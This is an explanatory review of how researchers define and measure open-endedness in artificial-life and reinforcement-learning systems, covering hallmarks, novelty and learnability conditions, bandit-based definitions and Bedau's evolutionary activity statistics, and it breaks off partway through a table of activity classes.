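# Measuring open-endedness, and why open-ended systems level off

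## What open-endedness is and what counts as a plateau

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing new and significant things instead of settling into a final state. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organism for about four billion years, from single cells to trees, birds and people. As far as anyone knows, its mechanisms are still at work. In *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) roughly define the property as "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". They note a large literature that also finds it in languages, legal systems, economies, art and science.

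The idea developed in artificial life, a field that studies living things by trying to build lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work from the 1990s. Researchers later adopted the broader term "open-endedness" as they began to accept that the process need not be biological, or even evolutionary.

An ordinary optimiser, by contrast, searches for the best answer to a fixed problem and produces nothing new once it has found one or got stuck. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) note that all of nature came out of something like one run of one algorithm, while a machine-learning run ends after yielding one solution, or perhaps a few. Programs modelled on evolution have mostly resembled the optimiser. They tend to converge or stall within days, and even those that seek variety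 for its own sake exhaust the possibilities of their worlds. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) still judged that no artificial-life system seemed to have reached the open-endedness of the biosphere.

### Evolution and learning in software

Software evolution starts with a population of small programs or strings of code. Each member has a genotype, the code it inherited. The computer copies some members, sometimes with random errors, and deletes others, so whatever helps a member leave copies becomes common. In a standard evolutionary algorithm, the programmer supplies a fitness function, which scores how well each member does some task, and high scorers leave more copies. Many artificial-life worlds have no fitness function.

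De Pinho and Sinapayen's program, the Tree of Life Simulation, shows how simple such a world can be. Creatures live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They inherit a speed, an energy capacity, a maximum age and a few similar numbers, plus sensors that determine which other creatures they can detect. They gain energy by eating others in the same cell, and they die of old age or when their energy runs out. They reproduce by cloning, and each clone has a 50 per cent chance of being a mutant. Nobody specifies what a good creature is, but those that eat and breed accumulate, and the family tree splits into visible branches.

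Reinforcement learning improves a program by trial and error instead of breeding a population. The program is an *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent picks an action in light of what has happened so far, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The rule that picks the actions, often a neural network, is the agent's *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that reward goes up. (Artificial-life researchers use "agent" for their evolved creatures too.)

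A fixed environment limits what an agent can learn. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine someone playing Go alone, placing black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent, whose white stones block the player's own, produces a game that has occupied people for millennia, because each player's improvement becomes a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*, a curriculum that the learners create by adapting to one another.

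### The hallmarks

Artificial-life researchers met in York in July 2015 to discuss open-ended evolution. The workshop report, *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), defines it loosely as evolution in which new organisms keep appearing and the system does not settle into a state after which nothing fundamentally new appears. The participants could not agree on a tighter definition, but they concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and that researchers should separate its *hallmarks*, or observable signs, from hypotheses about the underlying mechanisms. Researchers still make this distinction. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable consensus about the hallmarks and less about what a system needs in order to show them.

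The most basic hallmark of open-endedness is ongoing adaptive novelty, which means that new traits keep appearing and persist because they help their bearers survive or reproduce. Another hallmark is growth of complexity, either within organisms or between them, as when a food web grows more intricate while its species change little. The York group applied this second hallmark to the most complex organisms alive, not the average ones.

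Evolution of evolvability is a change in the capacity to evolve. In most programs, the designer fixes the rules for copying and mutation. If organisms carry those rules in their own code, evolution can change them.

In a major transition, individuals join to form a new kind of individual and lose the ability to reproduce on their own, as cells did when they formed animals. These new individuals can then evolve as a population, and perhaps merge again. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the term, thought that the known transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. The computer scientist David Ackley argued at York that each transition produces larger and slower individuals, so a finite world must eventually end up with a population of one.

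A single occurrence of any of these is not enough for open-endedness, because the definition requires a process that continues. One new adaptation or major transition may still be a considerable scientific result.

The York report sorted the hallmarks into two groups. After a further workshop in Tokyo, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) shortened the list in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* because the hallmarks overlapped. For example, a new kind of entity may be new because it has a new adaptation, and it may also be more complex. They also added semantic evolution, in which meanings change, as with the tags that website users attach to pictures. They reached no consensus on the best scheme and expected a later one to replace theirs.

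| What keeps happening | York category | Tokyo category |
|---|---|---|
| New adaptations | 1(a) | 1 |
| New kinds of entities | 1(b) | 1 |
| Entities grow more complex | 2(a) | 1 |
| Interactions grow more complex | 2(b) | 1 |
| Evolvability evolves | 1(d) | 2 |
| Major transitions | 1(c) | 3 |
| Meanings change | none | 4 |

The full wording of Tokyo category 1 is "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions", and Packard and colleagues concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They could not simply drop the word, because in 2019 Hintze had published a very simple system that generates new entities without end and, he claimed, satisfies every requirement anyone had proposed. The entities all differ, but they are statistically much the same. Hintze concluded that the field should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.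 Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agreed that better definitions were needed but flatly rejected the call to stop.

Novelty can be graded more exactly by how much it changes an observer's description of the system. Channon (2024) describes a scheme of this kind, from Banzhaf and colleagues, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. Flipping a bit in a genome is *variation*, because the existing model already covers it. A new species in an ecosystem is an *innovation*, because it changes the model. When solitary individuals form a colony, the change is called *emergence*, because the observer needs a new category to describe it. Hintze's system never gets beyond variation in any way that would impress an observer.

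### Three things called a plateau

When researchers report that a system has levelled off, they may mean that some measure has stopped rising, that new artifacts still arrive but have become trivial, or that agents have stopped gaining abilities. (An artifact is any one item in the system's output: an organism, an environment, a policy.)

Whether a system appears to plateau can depend on the measure. De Pinho and Sinapayen ran their simulation 20 times for two million steps each and treated every inherited value, such as a speed of 3, as a component. They added up how long each surviving component had existed. That total seemed to climb without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in the other 8. They then subtracted what chance alone would produce, using a shadow run, a parallel copy in which selection is random. The corrected total levelled off or fell in all 20 runs, including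 the 8 that had seemed open-ended, and the measure of newly successful components was mostly zero. However, de Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, and they acknowledge that counting whole creatures or species instead of inherited values might change the result.

No finite run can show that a curve will rise forever. Taylor and colleagues suggest fitting several functions to the data, some with a ceiling and some without, to see which fits best. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, the growth in fitness fits a power law, which has no ceiling. Another check is to raise the physical limits, such as memory or population size, and see whether the maximum rises too. Even the biosphere has a finite number of atoms, so, as Channon points out, a claim that its diversity is unbounded means that it has not reached the bound yet.

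A curve can also be flat because the statistic leaves out the kinds of novelty that nobody chose beforehand to count. For example, an observer who counts genes may miss the moment when organisms merge into colonies. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes this as the deeper cause of the field's disagreements, because most definitions fix the entities and dimensions in advance, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully foresee.

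Triviality is harder to detect because the system keeps producing output. Each run of Tierra, an early artificial-life world made of self-copying programs, eventually reached stasis. New variants kept appearing, but they were selectively neutral, meaning that they made no difference to survival. Stanley and colleagues describe a similar problem in searches that reward a simulated robot for walking in new ways. Once the search has found the interesting gaits, it can go on generating jittery ones almost indefinitely, but none is an innovation on the scale of the arrival of birds. Autocurricula can also fail this way. In a game with the structure of rock-paper-scissors, players can keep switching to the strategy that beats the current one, and after three switches they are back where they began. A simple count of new artifacts could miss the problem in all of these cases.

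Reinforcement-learning researchers more often focus on the agent's abilities. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes agents that find a good policy and then fail to learn new strategies once their learning curve flattens, because the challenges they face are finite. A very large supply of tasks may only postpone this. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. After about a month of training, its behaviour started to become less novel to a human observer. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

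Because a system can show some of these properties without others, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, measure a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately. Dolson had explained at York that a population must change to produce novelty, and must produce novelty for its complexity or meaningful diversity to grow. But change does not guarantee novelty, and a system can keep producing novelty for as long as it runs without becoming more complex.

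### Why complexity has no single measure

Channon prefers to measure an organism's complexity by the number of different components in it, which for a genome is something like the number of genes. This measure agrees fairly well with other ideas of biological complexity if plants are excluded. Other researchers use the length of the shortest program that could output a description of the object. The two measures can disagree, and the second has a serious flaw as a test of open-endedness.

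*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) states the flaw precisely. If C is a complexity measure and S(t) is the state of the system at time t, the system is open-ended with respect to C when for every t there is a time t′ with C(S(t′)) > C(S(t)). A system that only counts, printing every string of symbols in order, one per step, meets this definition when C is the length of the shortest program that produces the string. For any given length, only finitely many strings have a shorter description, so the system must keep reaching strings that need longer ones, and its complexity has no upper limit.

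Random strings are another problem. They have no description much shorter than themselves, so noise gets the highest score. We could class random strings as simple instead, but that would require a different measure.

Some researchers would leave complexity out of the definition. Channon argued at York that including it would make it impossible to ask whether open-ended evolution *causes* complexity to grow. Banzhaf held that unbounded novelty was enough.

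### Novelty, complexity and ability

Channon also gave a small example of how evolution's output may be of little value. If a population of variable-length bit strings evolves in a world that favours longer strings, new adaptations will keep evolving, each a little longer than the last, but no string will ever be able to do anything.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a similar objection to the definition Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which a system is open-ended if an observer finds its artifacts both hard to predict and possible to learn from. They argue that an agent could keep producing such policies without getting any better at its task. They would count only useful information. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average,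 to choose an action that earns it.

Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep turning new information into higher reward at a rate that does not fall to zero. This excludes environments where an agent keeps gaining information that doesn't help it earn more. Suppose there are ten slot machines, and each always pays the same amount, a random number between 0 and 1. One pull reveals that number to unlimited precision, which is an infinite amount of information. But the agent only has to decide which machine to play, and specifying one of ten takes at most log 10, about 2.3 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). Any information beyond that doesn't increase its reward. Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard slot-machine problems fail this test, and they construct one that passes.

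An agent's ability can keep growing and still be narrow. Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended for a human observer because it kept finding policies that could defeat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but all of that skill was at Go. Measuring an agent's *generality*, the range of unfamiliar tasks it can do, requires separate tests on tasks that were not part of its training.

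## The definition by novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their definition as one step in an argument that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, but the definition doesn't depend on that argument. It covers any process that produces a series of items, and it replaces the word "interesting" with two conditions on how well someone can predict the items.

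Their everyday example is a research lab that publishes papers while a student at another lab reads them. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. But reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones, which is partly why papers have citations. The lab is open-ended for that student if, however long it goes on publishing, later papers are still harder to predict and reading the earlier ones still helps.

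### The two conditions

The system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model of the system to predict a later one, the T-th. The *loss*, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is. A single prediction may be good or bad by luck, so both conditions use the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which we could estimate by averaging over many identical copies of the system.

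The system shows *novelty* if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any moment, then for any future artifact there is a later one, not necessarily the next, that the observer finds less predictable. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which uses the same definition, gives this frozen observer its own symbol, a "predictive state" that depends only on the first t artifacts. Hughes and colleagues compare the idea to the economist George Shackle's "potential surprise", which is how surprised you would be by an event if you still saw the world as you see it today.

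The system is *learnable* if, for every T and every pair t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the target stays put and the observer sees more before predicting it. More history must always help.

The simplest loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, the number of artifacts between the last one seen and the one to predict.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
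|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The loss rises along every row, which is novelty. After one artifact, the observer's loss is 4 on artifact 5 and 5 on artifact 6. The loss falls down every column, which is learnability. After three artifacts, the observer's loss on artifact 5 is 2 instead of 4. The pattern always holds because increasing T by 1 adds 1 to the loss and increasing t by 1 subtracts 1.

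An observer that keeps learning always has a loss of 1 on the next artifact. The rising loss in the rows applies only to an observer that stopped learning at some point, so a person who kept up might not feel that the system was getting any stranger.

A system can also satisfy novelty while its loss stays below a fixed limit. Suppose the loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t), which gives 0.5 for the next artifact, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. A less predictable artifact always comes later, so the condition holds, although the differences soon become too small to notice.

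### Two televisions

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why they need both conditions. They first imagine one that shows only random noise. A single pixel is enough to illustrate this case. In each frame it is white (1) or black (0) with equal chance, and an observer who doesn't know the odds predicts each future frame by the share of white frames so far. After t frames, the expected squared error is 1/4 + 1/(4t), which is 0.5 after one frame, 0.275 after ten and 0.2525 after a hundred.

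The error keeps falling as the observer watches more frames, so the pixel is learnable, though chance keeps the expected error from falling below 0.25. But for an observer who stops learning after ten frames, the expected error is 0.275 on both frame 11 and frame 11 million. Later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the pixel fails the novelty condition. Under the strict formula, the noisy television is never novel, although Hughes and colleagues describe it as losing its novelty once the observer's model has converged.

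This is a real gain over measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program, which gives noise the highest score of all.

The other television also shows noise, but every so often someone presses the remote control and switches it to a new, arbitrary kind. Now the observer may get a fresh surprise at each switch. The trouble is that frames from old channels carry no information about a channel that hasn't come on yet. A longer history stops helping, and learnability fails. (Strictly, novelty would also need later channels to be harder to predict than earlier ones, and not merely different.)

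### How the verdict depends on the observer

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien observing a system that designs aircraft. The designs are new to the mouse, but it can't learn from them. The alien understands them all, but it may find nothing new. The designs are both novel and learnable only for the student.

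Suppose an oracle already knows the perfect strategy for Go. It watches successive versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and tries to predict how often each will beat it. The oracle is never surprised, so AlphaZero is not open-ended for it. For an average player, AlphaZero becomes novel early in training, but its style later grows so unusual that the player can't work out what to learn from it. AlphaZero is open-ended for an observer only while that observer can still learn from it.

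The oracle's judgment depends on what it chose to predict. If it had tried to predict AlphaZero's moves instead of the results, it might well have often been wrong, since a player can lose to perfect play in many ways. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and use the loss to represent what the observer finds interesting. The research student cares about a paper's method and not its font, so only the method enters the loss. But they require the observer to choose the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the artifacts, invent an interesting sequence of its own and credit that to the system.

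Observers also have limited time, which Hughes and colleagues represent with a time horizon τ. They call a system *finitely* open-ended if the two conditions hold for t and T below τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if they hold however large τ is. They class AdA, the agent mentioned earlier, as finitely open-ended with a horizon of about a month. The finite definition can't be read strictly, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later artifact that could be more surprising.

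An observer's memory can become a limit before time does. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order will keep finding surprising ones, and the earlier articles will help with the later ones, until the reader starts to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is, for example, will find the chain rule harder. Having read more articles then doesn't reliably help with later ones, and learnability fails. On a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would understand every article, and novelty would run out first.

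By these standards, Hughes and colleagues consider POET, a system in which environments and agents evolve together, to be open-ended for a while. They say language models trained on fixed datasets are not open-ended for any observer who can model the data. They also allow a system to be its own observer, as when a program improves by playing against itself and learning from what its search discovers.

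A system can be open-ended without being thorough. AlphaZero's training kept producing policies that surprised experts, but it missed some strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Researchers have found that these strategies defeat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

### Looser conditions and the version by compression

The learnability condition is severe. It requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a lab could fail it by publishing a single paper on an unrelated subject. Hughes and colleagues therefore sketch a more practical version:

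P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ.

This version uses the observer's actual loss on a given run instead of the expected loss. The observer may sometimes do no better after seeing more, as long as the probability of this stays below some small number δ. They suggest loosening novelty in the same way and leave open whether δ should be constant or depend on t, t′ and T.

Hughes and colleagues also restate the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using a code that depends on the artifacts seen so far. A good code gives short strings to whatever the observer expects. Novelty means that, for a frozen code, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string. Learnability means that a code built on more history gives a shorter string for the same artifact. They conjecture that the two versions of the definition are equivalent under suitable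 conditions, but they don't prove it.

An exact code spends bits on every detail, including ones nobody cares about, so a refinement of the compression version lets the observer reconstruct an artifact with a small error. Plotting the fewest bits needed against the size of the error allowed gives a rate-distortion curve. A system would be open-ended in a broad sense if later artifacts raised this curve for a frozen observer and more history lowered it again. This could be made exact in several ways, such as requiring the curve to move at every point or requiring only the area under it to change.

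### A random walk passes the test

Hughes and colleagues do not discuss random walks, but a short calculation from their definition shows that one satisfies it.

A walker tosses a coin every second and steps one metre to the left or to the right. The artifacts are the walker's positions, and the loss is the squared error in metres. Steps in the two directions are equally likely, so the best prediction of any future position is the present one. The walker takes T − t independent steps between times t and T. Each step has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent steps add, so the expected squared error is T − t. For steps of variance σ², it is σ²(T − t).

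The table above therefore applies to this walker. The walk meets both the novelty and learnability conditions forever, but it accumulates nothing, since its millionth position is the same kind of thing as its tenth.

A walk can meet both conditions even if the walker never gets more than two metres from the starting point. Suppose that before each step the walker moves halfway back to the start. The best prediction then gets closer to the start as T gets further away, and the expected squared error is 1 for the next position, 1.25 for the one after, then 1.3125, rising towards 4/3.

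Compression does not protect against this either. With the original walk, a frozen code uses about half a bit more on average each time the gap T − t doubles, so the strings keep getting longer, slowly but without limit.

A defender of the definition can reply that the choice of loss expresses what we find interesting, and that the walker's position isn't interesting. If the observer predicts the direction of each step instead, the walk is equivalent to the flickering pixel and fails the novelty condition. This is a fair defence, and it fits what Hughes and colleagues write about fonts and methods. But it means the same walk is open-ended or not depending on whether we record positions or steps, and nothing in the two conditions favours either choice. Since the observer has to fix the loss without knowing the system, we can't pick steps just because positions gave a silly answer. The definition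 still depends on a judgement about what is interesting, although the choice of loss makes that judgement explicit.

The "relaxed" learnability condition is stricter than the original for the random walk. Suppose one observer predicts the walker's position two seconds ahead, and another waits one second before predicting the same position. Half the time the two steps cancel out, so the first observer is exactly right and the second is off by a metre. The observer with the longer history therefore does worse in half of all runs, and the walk fails the condition for any small δ. Many noisy systems with real structure would fail it too.

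### Sigaud and colleagues' earlier definition

A year earlier, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) tried to define "open-ended learning" in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. More than 200 machine learning papers used the phrase in 2022, but hardly any defined it. Earlier attempts had combined many properties, such as autonomy and curiosity, but Sigaud and colleagues looked for a single one. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will still generate something new to that observer later.

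The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct items, since each new one adds to the count. This excludes an agent that cycles forever among a fixed set of policies, even if it never stops changing.

Sigaud and colleagues focused mainly on *goal-conditioned* agents, which receive a goal along with their observations and learn to reach it. In their terms, a learning problem is open-ended if the process that supplies the goals is open-ended. The goals may come from the environment, a teacher or the agent itself. They point out that this definition includes some very dull problems. An agent could aim to count to ever larger numbers, or a robot could aim for speeds ever closer to its maximum. A naive observer would have to call each of these goals new.

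They suggest two solutions. One is for the observer to require that a new item be substantially new. The other is to ask for new *kinds* of goals, with one open-ended process creating spaces of possible goals and another drawing goals from each space. They concede that the spaces themselves could differ in trivial ways.

Hughes and colleagues regard their definition as related to this one but more precise, because it specifies what "new" means. The two definitions disagree about dull cases. An observer who has worked out that the goals go 1, 2, 3 will predict every later one perfectly, so the loss stays at zero and there is no novelty. White noise also fails their definition, although it can supply endless items that differ from all earlier ones. The random walk satisfies both definitions because it keeps reaching new positions.

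Because no one can observe an agent forever, Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many distinct goals it has found or mastered and extrapolating. A count that levels off would rule out open-endedness, while a straight line or even a logarithmic curve would support it. Telling a logarithmic curve from one that is about to flatten takes a very long run. They also describe a test by Cartoni and Baldassarre in which an agent first explores for a long period with no rewards or goals, then faces tasks drawn from the same environment. The test allows researchers to compare different agents, but it measures what they have learned, not whether they would keep learning.

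They name the main weakness of their definition themselves: it doesn't imply that the agent gets better at anything.

### Information that improves performance

Zhu and Van Roy make the same objection to the 2024 definition. A Go program's choice of openings could drift like the random walk. Its successive policies would then be novel and learnable to an observer who records openings, even if its strength never changed.

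Their alternative applies to environments, and so far only to the simplest kind, called *bandits* after the slot machine. In a bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The environment has hidden properties, written θ, that determine each action's average reward. These properties never change, so the agent can improve only by learning more about them.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ, the least information needed to earn it, has this exact form:

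B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the hidden properties θ and the action A. It measures how much someone could infer about θ, on average, from seeing the action alone. An action chosen at random gives no information about θ, so any reward it earns has a bit-equivalent of zero.

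If a prize of 1 is behind exactly one of 1,024 closed doors, an agent that guesses blindly needs no information and earns 1/1,024 on average. To win every time, it needs 10 bits of information to identify the right door, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To win half the time, it needs only about 4 bits.

Ten bits is the ceiling for any bandit with 1,024 actions, whatever lies behind the doors. The mutual information can't exceed the information in the action itself, and that is largest when all the actions are equally likely, which gives log₂ 1,024 = 10. As with the ten slot machines earlier, anything more the agent learns doesn't help it choose. (Zhu and Van Roy count in nats, in which the same ceiling is about 6.9.)

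They call a bandit open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow at least in proportion to time. They average the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward at each step over the first T steps, and this average must stay above cT for some positive constant c once T is large. With c = 0.1 bits, for example, the average would have to pass 100 bits by step 1,000. A bandit with 1,024 actions would fall short soon after step 100.

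An unlimited supply of actions is not enough to meet this standard. If there are infinitely many slot machines whose average payouts are independent of one another, then after T pulls the agent has tried at most T of them and cannot tell the rest apart. The number of bits needed to name the best one so far keeps growing, but far too slowly, since it is at most log₂ T, or about 20 after a million pulls.

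Zhu and Van Roy then build an environment that does pass, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches. An action turns on any finite number of them, and the reward is the sum of the hidden values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. Each value comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so a switch picked at random lowers the reward by 1 on average, but about 16 per cent of switches raise it. The agent can always earn more by testing further switches and keeping the good ones, and the information it needs grows with every switch it adds.

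Standard methods fail here because they cover either too few switches or too many. An agent that only ever considers the first ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, so the 10-bit ceiling applies again. With Thompson sampling, a popular method, the agent considers every switch. At each step, it draws a guess about the hidden values from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. Whatever it draws, about 16 per cent of the infinitely many untested switches will look good, so it has no best action. Cutting the row off at a very distant point doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 untested switches, the agent would turn on about 159 of them and expect to lose about 159.

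The successful agent considers a limited number of switches and raises the limit slowly enough to learn about the switches it already has. Zhu and Van Roy prove that, with a suitable schedule, this agent attains growth in proportion to T and that no agent can do better. The bandit is still open-ended when rewards are bounded, for example when a function maps the total to a number between 0 and 1 that sets the probability of a single payout.

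The definition handles the drifting Go program well, but it requires a reward, and the biosphere has no predefined one. Zhu and Van Roy have not yet extended the definition to environments that have states or change over time, which nearly all other open-endedness research uses. Their agent also relies on a schedule that someone has to supply.

The insatiable bandit is also monotonous. Every switch is the same kind of thing, and learning about one gives no information about any other. The bandit shows that improvement can require endless information, but few people would say it resembles evolution.

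### Whether anyone can measure it

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham object on more basic grounds that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. A measure depends on a model of the system, because someone has to decide what the system's parts are and which of their properties to track. An open-ended system will eventually do something that the model can't represent, and no measure built on that model can capture it.

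Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs and copy one another. The runs were designed to test whether spreading the strings out in space protects them against parasites. It did, and the arms race with the parasites also produced a range of unexpected behaviour. According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham began with a general measure of evolutionary activity, then designed further measures for the particular innovations they found. They argue that any study of an open-ended system will have to do the same.

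In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) connects the argument to the earlier distinction between variation within a model and innovations that change the model. Variation only explores an existing space. An open-ended system must keep changing that space, so the tools for analysing the system must be able to change too. By this standard, the insatiable bandit produces only variation, even though it supplies endless information.

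Hughes and colleagues reject the conclusion. They argue that open-endedness becomes objective once we fix the observer, and that people can then prove theorems and run experiments about it. If we care about open-endedness for humans, we can test how well humans predict the system. Different observers will reach different verdicts, but each verdict is a fact about a particular system and its observer.

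They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree. This would happen if those observers all came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Such agreement might not be very useful, though. After observing any deterministic program for long enough, a predictor of this kind would put nearly all its weight on explanations that match the program perfectly. It could then predict almost everything the program did, however far ahead. The open-endedness that people see in such programs would therefore depend on their predicting less well than Solomonoff induction.

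The reply about fixed observers does establish that there is something to measure. But the observer has to choose a loss before knowing the system, and Stepney and Hickinbotham worry that the important novelty will appear in features nobody thought to include. The gene-counting observer from earlier was also fixed and objective, and it could still miss the first colony. The objection is much weaker against a human observer, who can notice a colony without having listed it in advance. This is one reason to look for observers more flexible than a formula.

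### Attempts with human and model observers

Hughes and colleagues suggest three practical methods: asking people to judge the artifacts, asking a language model to judge them, or training a predictor on the artifacts as they arrive. For human judges, they cite evidence from Go, where players can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying how it plays. This supports learnability in a loose sense, but it is far from showing that each earlier policy makes every later one easier to predict.

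Recent studies have measured either novelty or learnability. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), three trained annotators independently rated 300 episodes of AI agents' work on machine-learning problems, on a scale from 0 for routine to 4 for transformational. The study compared their ratings with those of GPT-5, which used the same scale, and with automatic measures such as the share of algorithmic concepts that had not appeared in any earlier episode. These ratings measure novelty relative to the agent's own past attempts. To judge novelty against human work, the study retrieved the most similar human solutions and had GPT-5 compare the agent's approach with them. All of these methods rate novelty without requiring an observer to predict anything.

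*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) comes closer to learnability. It pairs an image generator with a second model, the Appraiser, and rewards the generator by how much the Appraiser's loss falls after a period of learning. Noise gets little reward because the Appraiser can't learn it, and a familiar picture gets little because the loss was already low. However, this reward applies to one output at a time, while Hughes and colleagues' condition applies to a sequence in which earlier artifacts have to help with later ones.

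*TerraLingua* describes a simulated world of language-model agents, with another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", as the outside observer. After a run, the observer reads the logs, marks notable events and assesses how novel and complex the agents' artifacts are. Because it gives its findings in ordinary language, it can report things that a fixed statistic would miss, which partly answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection.

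It is uncertain how far such an observer can be trusted. Some researchers expect that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is worthwhile from their training text. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) doubts that present models are close to any universal notion of interestingness, and finds it unclear how well they can tell a promising direction from a dead end. This uncertainty matters most for an open-ended system, because its best artifacts should be unlike anything in the training data.

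None of these studies directly tests the definition by filling in a table like the one above. Researchers could train copies of one predictor on the first 100, 200 and 300 artifacts, score each copy on artifacts 400, 500 and 600, and repeat the run often enough to average out luck. Nine scores can't prove that a system will stay open-ended forever. But a row that had stopped rising, or a column that had stopped falling, would be good evidence that the system was no longer open-ended for that predictor, and would show which of the two conditions had failed.

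## Evolutionary activity statistics and the Geb simulation

The first quantitative test of open-ended evolution needs only a record of when each part of a system existed, not an observer who makes predictions. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard applied the idea to a simulated population of bugs in 1992, and Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used it to sort evolving systems into classes in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They reasoned that selection tends to discard whatever doesn't help, so a gene that stays in use for a long time is probably useful. A system that keeps gaining such genes while retaining the old ones is therefore accumulating adaptations.

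### Counting how long components last

The researcher first decides what counts as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. A component's *activity* is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far, or zero if it is currently absent. If the component returns, the count resumes from its previous value.

The number of components present at time t is the *diversity*, D(t). The sum of their activities is the *total activity*, A(t), and A(t)/D(t) is the *mean activity*. If a system contains two genes, one present for five steps so far and the other for three, its diversity is 2, its total activity is 8 and its mean activity is 4. Total activity can grow because there are more components or because the components last longer.

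Neither kind of growth shows that anything new is arriving. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues define *new activity* as the summed activity of components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful, divided by the diversity.

Components can also last by luck, so the method needs a shadow run. Bedau and colleagues built one for Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen agent reproduces in the shadow run, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow agent dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both runs, so only selection differs.

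When Echo runs with almost no mutation, the population consists of a single genotype, whose activity rises by one at every step for as long as the program runs. Without the shadow for comparison, a graph of this activity would look like continual progress. The shadow's activity rises in exactly the same way, so subtracting it leaves zero.

### The classes and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues originally sorted evolutionary dynamics into three classes. They included unbounded diversity in the definition of the third because they had never seen unbounded mean activity after allowing for chance. Alastair Channon later split the third class into three.

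| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | bounded | zero | zero | Echo's shadow runs |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates |
| 3a: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |
| 3b: unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb, as tested in 2006 |
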